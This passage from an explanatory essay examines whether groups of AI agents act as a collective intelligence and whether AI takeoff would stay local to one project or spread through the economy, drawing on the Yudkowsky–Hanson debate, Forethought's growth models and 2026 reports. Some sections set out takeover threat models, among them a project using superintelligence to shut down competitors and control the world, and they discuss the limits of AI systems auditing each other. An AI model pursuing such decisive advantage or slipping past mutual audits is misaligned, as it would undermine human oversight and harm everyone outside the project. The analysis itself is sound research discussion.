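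The two million agents therefore fail the test for collective intelligence by a wide margin. The budgets were not matched, but the group failed because most agents never worked on the questions, and nobody had told them to. The human volunteers in Woolley's experiments, by contrast, had clear tasks and sat together in a room, and a company's employees reply to messages because it is part of their job. The result is good evidence that a large population of agents does not become a society of problem solvers by itself, but it provides little evidence about a company that gives its agents orders.

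### Which problems rules can fix

If a group of agents performs badly, its owner can use a better model or change how the agents work together. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared the two in a series of artificial problems. One was a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards that each narrowed down the answer. Agents running on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, copied out the cards they could see. The system checked each copy against the card and put all the clues into one table, which a final agent used to answer the puzzle.

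When three agents saw two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. When four agents saw four different cards each, so that together they saw all 16, the group was always right. A model about nine times as large, with the same number of calls but without those rules, scored 58 percentage points lower. Han did not match the number of tokens, but the larger model needs roughly nine times as much computing for text of the same length, so the group of smaller models may well have used less computing. However, the larger model also reasoned from partial views of the evidence, and a single agent that could read all 16 cards at once might not need a group.

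Human groups have the same weakness. Han cites a review of 65 studies in which groups talked much more about facts that everybody knew than about facts that only one member knew. These groups were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

| What goes wrong | The rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Important clues never reach the final agent | Hand out every clue once and collect them in a table | 58 points better than the larger model |
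| Some reports are faulty | Check every report before using it | 100% right instead of 0% |
| Several agents repeat the same wrong claim | Check whether each claim has separate support | 68 points better than the larger model |
| Agents lie for private gain | Audit one report in ten | 54% right instead of 27% |

The agents that lied were simple simulated ones. When Han gave language models a chance to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment couldn't show whether audits would deter them. In the simulation, punishments had no effect when the auditor couldn't tell a false report from a true one. This seriously limits Evans and colleagues' plan to have AI systems check each other, because an auditor with the same blind spots as the system it audits has much the same problem.

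Better models can make some rules unnecessary. In three further tests, Han examined whether agents kept their information up to date, sent evidence to the right specialist and dealt sensibly with unreliable reports. Rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules in any of the tests, apparently because it could do the same work without them. Each test had only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, because a capable agent can sort out a muddled record it can see but can't use information that no other agent passed on.

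### Markets for agents

A market can get agents to share what they know by paying them for it. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which traders bet on when datasets would be released. A sponsor with a fixed budget paid for searching for news, keeping enough money in the market for people to trade, and deciding who had won each bet. Some traders had strong AI agents acting for them, some had weak ones, and some were slow.

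Designing all the market's functions together, instead of tuning each one separately, raised the market's overall performance score from 2.62 to 4.69 on the same budget. The joint design did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. A small change in pay could also do a lot of harm. When the sponsor paid the news-gathering agent per report, the agent filled the record with repeats, and the number of bets settled wrongly rose from 0.8 to 2.2 per world.

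Another change replaced continuous trading with batches, in which everyone trades at the same price. This turned the slow traders' average loss into a profit, and made no difference when all the traders were fast. But in a smaller test with Claude agents, batches improved the market in all six worlds without protecting the slow traders.

These results show that the rules of a market can matter as much as the traders. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the market with a simple average of the agents' forecasts or with one agent on the same budget, so the results don't show that a market is a good way to combine what agents know. Averages can do very well. In a forecasting tournament they cite, 12 language models together were about as accurate as a group of 925 people.

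A 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This counts somewhat against the view that humans will share in the next leap in intelligence. However, the review covers older systems, and on a task where AI is much better, a person can only lower the average.

### Many attempts and one good check

Groups of agents do best when somebody can recognise a right answer. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, while the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time. Some of the extra right answers must have been lucky guesses, but a reliable check would still have let the group easily beat its best member.

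In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. If each attempt at a proof has a chance *q* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that one attempt produces a correct proof, is 1%, at least one of a thousand independent attempts will succeed more than 99.99% of the time. A check can identify a correct proof among them, but a vote wouldn't help, because only about ten of the thousand copies would have one. If *q* is zero, a check can't help either, because no copy will ever find the proof.

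Most of the large agent projects of 2026 have this form, including OpenAI's attempt at about 4,000 open mathematical problems. Genewein and colleagues also mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Testing can show whether a flaw like this is real. The 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language was Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. Its developers could compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.

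On work like this, one agent with the same total budget could in principle do as well as the group, but it would take far longer. If each of the 4,000 mathematical problems took an hour, a single agent would need more than five months, while 4,000 agents could finish in an hour. The group needs about the same total budget as the single agent because its agents hardly need to communicate.

A group that works on one deep problem is harder to judge. OpenAI, for example, reportedly used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations. The agents may have shared useful partial results, or a few of them may have done nearly all the useful work, as in the World Team's chess game against Kasparov. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same budget to a much smaller team with more time to think.

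### A takeoff made of many copies

The human findings about dividing work, checking answers and keeping communication overhead low seem to hold for AI agents too. But human groups are a poor guide to how independent AI agents are, because even people who have read the same books differ more than copies of one model do. The number of copies a cluster runs is therefore a misleading measure of its ability. If Colossus 2 ran 25 million agents on separate problems, it would do nearly 25 million times as much work as one agent. But the votes of those same agents on a single question would be worth only about three independent votes if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

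In AI research, agents can write programs, look for bugs and analyse thousands of experiments separately, but somebody still has to choose which large experiment to run. A million copies of one agent would tend to favour the same choice, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that it was right. They could all pursue the same mistaken idea for months, much as most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on acid. Takeoff would therefore probably move quickly where computers can check the work and much more slowly where progress depends on judgement.

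Copies might become less alike over time. In most of these experiments, the agents did one short task and started with no separate experience. Agents that worked on different projects for a year and remembered them could develop different skills and make different mistakes. This would make them more useful advisers to each other, but their owner could no longer assume that every copy would behave like the one the owner had tested.

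AI groups could also improve by being reorganised, even if the model stays the same. Agents' score on Han's card puzzle rose from 26% to 100% when they saw more of the cards and passed on every clue. A human company can take years to change how its departments share information, whereas the owner of a cluster could try a thousand arrangements in a day and keep the best. That could produce a sudden jump in what existing models can do, if the owner can reliably tell which arrangement is best.

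## Would the gains stay in one project or spread through the economy?

A company that found a much better way to organise its AI copies could keep the method to itself or sell services based on it. Secrecy would protect its lead, while sales would pay for more chips but let rivals study the services they bought. Takeoff would be local if the leading project improved faster than others could copy it, and distributed if they kept up.

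### What narrows a lead and what widens it

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best of several competing firms gets ahead of the rest, using lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. A lead tends to be small when rivals can find out how the best product works, or when firms buy from each other, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. It tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning one round makes the next easier to win.

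| What spreads gains | How it works in AI | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | A developer sells access to its model, so its customers get much of the benefit | The developer keeps its best model for its own use |
| Copying | Rivals train on a model's outputs, or repeat a method once they know it works | Restricted access and better security |
| Hiring | Researchers take what they know to a new employer | AI copies do the research, and copies can't resign |
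| Publication | Papers and downloadable models give everyone the same methods | Companies publish less |
| Specialised suppliers | Chip makers sell each new generation to many developers | One buyer outbids the rest, or a government bans exports |

Automation would change hiring the most. If a laboratory were staffed by copies of an AI model, competitors could no longer learn its secrets by hiring its employees, but a thief who stole the model's weights would get the entire workforce.

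A leader can also use its AI to build the next one. Yudkowsky explained that the benefit depends on how much of the progress a company uses is its own. If a company creates only 1% of that progress, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a percent, because the other 99% still arrives from outside at the old pace. If it created 80%, the same improvement would speed it up by 40%. Using AI to build better AI therefore speeds up a project greatly only when the project hardly depends on anyone else, and today's AI companies still depend on other people's chips and published research.

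Computing power could also concentrate gains. A company with better algorithms can earn more from each chip than its rivals, so it can afford to outbid them for chips. But owners of computing power have a reason to sell it. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with its competitor Anthropic.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If ability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead has an advantage of

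2^(*L*/*d*)

| Ability doubles every | Advantage from a six-month lead | Longest lag that keeps a follower as close as in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1 week |

A six-month lead hardly matters when ability doubles every two years, but when ability doubles every two months, a leader six months ahead has eight times the ability of its nearest rival. When the rival reaches that level six months later, the leader will still have eight times the rival's ability.

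To stay as close as before, followers would have to copy each advance within two weeks. People can't change jobs or install new chips that quickly. AI could do some of the copying, and reproducing a result is usually easier than discovering it, so the lag might shrink as progress sped up. The lag would probably shrink less for hardware than for software.

These figures depend on how we measure "ability". Genewein and colleagues describe a trend in which effective compute grows tenfold each year, doubling about every three and a half months. If we measure ability by effective compute, a six-month lead is about a threefold advantage, and no AI company has been able to shut out its rivals with a lead of that size. An eightfold advantage would be large, but not obviously decisive.

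### When a lead compounds

With steady doubling, the leader's advantage stays the same size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI lets it turn output into more labour. In its simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after *t* years,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

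where *k* sets the pace. Take two countries that don't trade, with outputs of 2 and 1, and let *k* be 0.01. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.7, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After 49 years they are 100 and 2. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then, but by that time the smaller country may no longer matter economically.

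Trade among other countries changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with each other. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest this way. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable gain would take the American share to about 70%.

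The harder obstacle is that technology spreads. Forethought expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would do so.

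A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the rest of the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and used it to acquire $1 trillion of factories and machines, it would need nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. That would take nine months if its machines doubled every month. Forethought had earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need nine years, a very long time to keep a monopoly. Forethought later added that faster doubling would be more plausible after an explosion in AI software. Even then, the company would need the government to stand by while it built an industrial base larger than any country's.

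### Why firms stop growing

In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market takes time and money. A bakery employs a driver and tells them where to go because hiring one for each delivery would mean finding a driver and negotiating pay every time.

By the same reasoning, the bakery could avoid the trouble of buying flour by running its own mill and wheat farm, but organising people also costs money. That cost rises as a firm grows, because managers have more to keep track of and make worse decisions about where to put people and equipment. Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making the same transaction in the market.

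Copies of an AI would make it much cheaper to organise work within a firm, as in Patel's picture of a firm whose managers are all the same mind. They would also make it cheaper to trade between firms, because agents from different companies could find each other, compare offers and agree on a contract in seconds. Coase noticed that the telephone also reduces both costs, and that whether it makes firms larger or smaller depends on which cost falls more.

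The cost of organising may fall further, because agents in the same company can share everything they know without worrying that a trading partner will exploit it. Training might also remove conflicts between them. A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a LessWrong post about Hanson's views, points out that training adjusts every part of a neural network towards one objective. The commenter suspects that Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive could tie the share price directly to changes in employees' brains.

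But training needs a measurable objective, and a firm that traded little with others would lack the outside measure of success that Branwen thinks planning needs. Its copies would also make the same mistakes, whereas separate firms try different things and those with the worst ideas go bankrupt. Easier communication therefore seems to raise Coase's limit on the size of firms without removing it. The limit could rise a long way before one firm made up the whole economy. The world's largest private employer has 2.1 million staff, and a firm a hundred times that size would still employ only about 6% of the world's workers.

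### Yudkowsky's two extremes

Yudkowsky began his discussion of local and distributed takeoff with a puzzle about countries. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should move further and further ahead. It doesn't, because knowledge crosses borders. When he was writing, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, since China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. He then described two opposite ways an intelligence explosion might go:

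| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
| New discoveries | Mostly secret | Mostly for sale |
| Main source of improvement | The AI's changes to itself | The whole economy of AIs |
| A very large AI | Still acts as one | Splits into parts with their own goals |
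| Small leads | Grow enormously near the end | Stay small, because laggards catch up |

In the local case, a project only seven days ahead might reach superintelligence or a powerful new technology first, then use it to shut down its competitors. In the global case, inventors do better by selling their inventions than by keeping them to themselves. Stephen King, for example, can sell a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and use the money to buy other people's books.

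Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns would produce a single winner regardless of other conditions. His deliberately absurd example was a trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. A rival would be unlikely to find it in that time, and the finder would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because using it would give them control of the world.

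He leaned towards the local case mainly because he expected very large returns, and to a lesser degree because AI designs in 2013 were so varied. But computer chess made him think the global case was "not completely unthinkable," because progress sped up once programmers published the code of strong programs and could build on each other's improvements.

As of late 2026, a few companies lead, as in the local case, but they mostly build similar kinds of models and sell access to them, so the world fits neither column.

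### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers that the economy has always had many feedback loops. A larger population contains more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, which make better transport worth building. Tool makers use their own tools, and cities attract more people as they grow. Yet no firm or city has ever outgrown the rest of the world by itself.

Hanson also pointed out that fast chips and code that can rewrite itself are available to every AI project, so they can't explain why one of them would win. This weakens many arguments from the advantages of digital minds. The winner would need an insight that the others lacked, and it would have to lead to further insights before anyone else caught up. Hanson thinks such insights are very rare. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson gives 15 short reasons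 for this view and compares the local scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. One reader complained that the sources Hanson cites are much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

The historical argument depends on where one draws the boundary around the group that started each transition. In 2023 Hanson wrote that large parts of the world had "exploded together" in past transitions. A commenter on *I don't get it* replied that each began somewhere small, with a few thousand early humans in East Africa, perhaps a million people at most in Mesopotamia and a few million in Britain. However, people in several other parts of the world invented farming independently, and Britain's neighbours copied its factories within decades, so only the first humans left everyone else behind for good. The same commenter thinks AI development already involves as many people and resources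 as the earlier transitions did at the start, or significantly more.

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The debate mainly made people less sure, as support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32 and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33.

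### Who predicted better?

About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the published version and scored the predictions that events had since tested.

| Question | Whose view did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, with its hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
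| Could different AIs easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Would AI need the knowledge that humans had built up? | Unclear |

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. According to one commenter's figures, algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

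Other commenters disputed the result on sharing. One point in the scoring was that developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights. That works only for models that began their training together, and companies still train most new models from scratch. But hobbyists had already used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 to train versions of Meta's LLaMA model, which passed on some of GPT-4's abilities without access to its weights. Yudkowsky was right to expect that different AIs would have great trouble understanding each other's internal concepts, but a rival can still learn a lot from a model's answers.

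Hanson's predictions score slightly better than Yudkowsky's, though one reader chose and scored them all, and several overlap. The central prediction, Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would pull far ahead once it did most of the work of improving itself, remains untested because people have directed that work so far. He had allowed that progress might be fairly smooth while people were still driving it, so the smooth progress to date is weaker evidence against him than it seems.

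### Secret models and close followers

In 2026, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by months. Part of the reason the gap is this small is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In November, the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, a company that sells access to its model also helps its competitors catch up, because they can train on its outputs.

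However, the leading companies may stop selling their best models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Some employees doubt that the companies can ever release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

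The companies are keeping these models private for safety, but secrecy would affect competitors the same way regardless. Outsiders couldn't train on the models' answers, while the companies could still use the models for research. The familiar estimate that followers are months behind compares them with public models. They must be further behind the internal ones, and outsiders can't measure how far. At least two companies have such models, so no company has a monopoly, but the group that shares in the gains could become very small.

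Holding back would also cost a lot of money. In 2008 Hanson predicted that once brain emulations cost much less than human workers, some project would start selling them, because the revenue would probably be too tempting to refuse, even at the risk of leaks. AI companies face the same temptation, and one that gave up the revenue would have less to spend on chips than a rival that kept selling. If a company that held back still moved further ahead with each new model, Yudkowsky would have been right that improvement inside one project can beat the rest of the world's efforts. If its rivals stayed within a few months of it, that would be strong evidence for Hanson's view.
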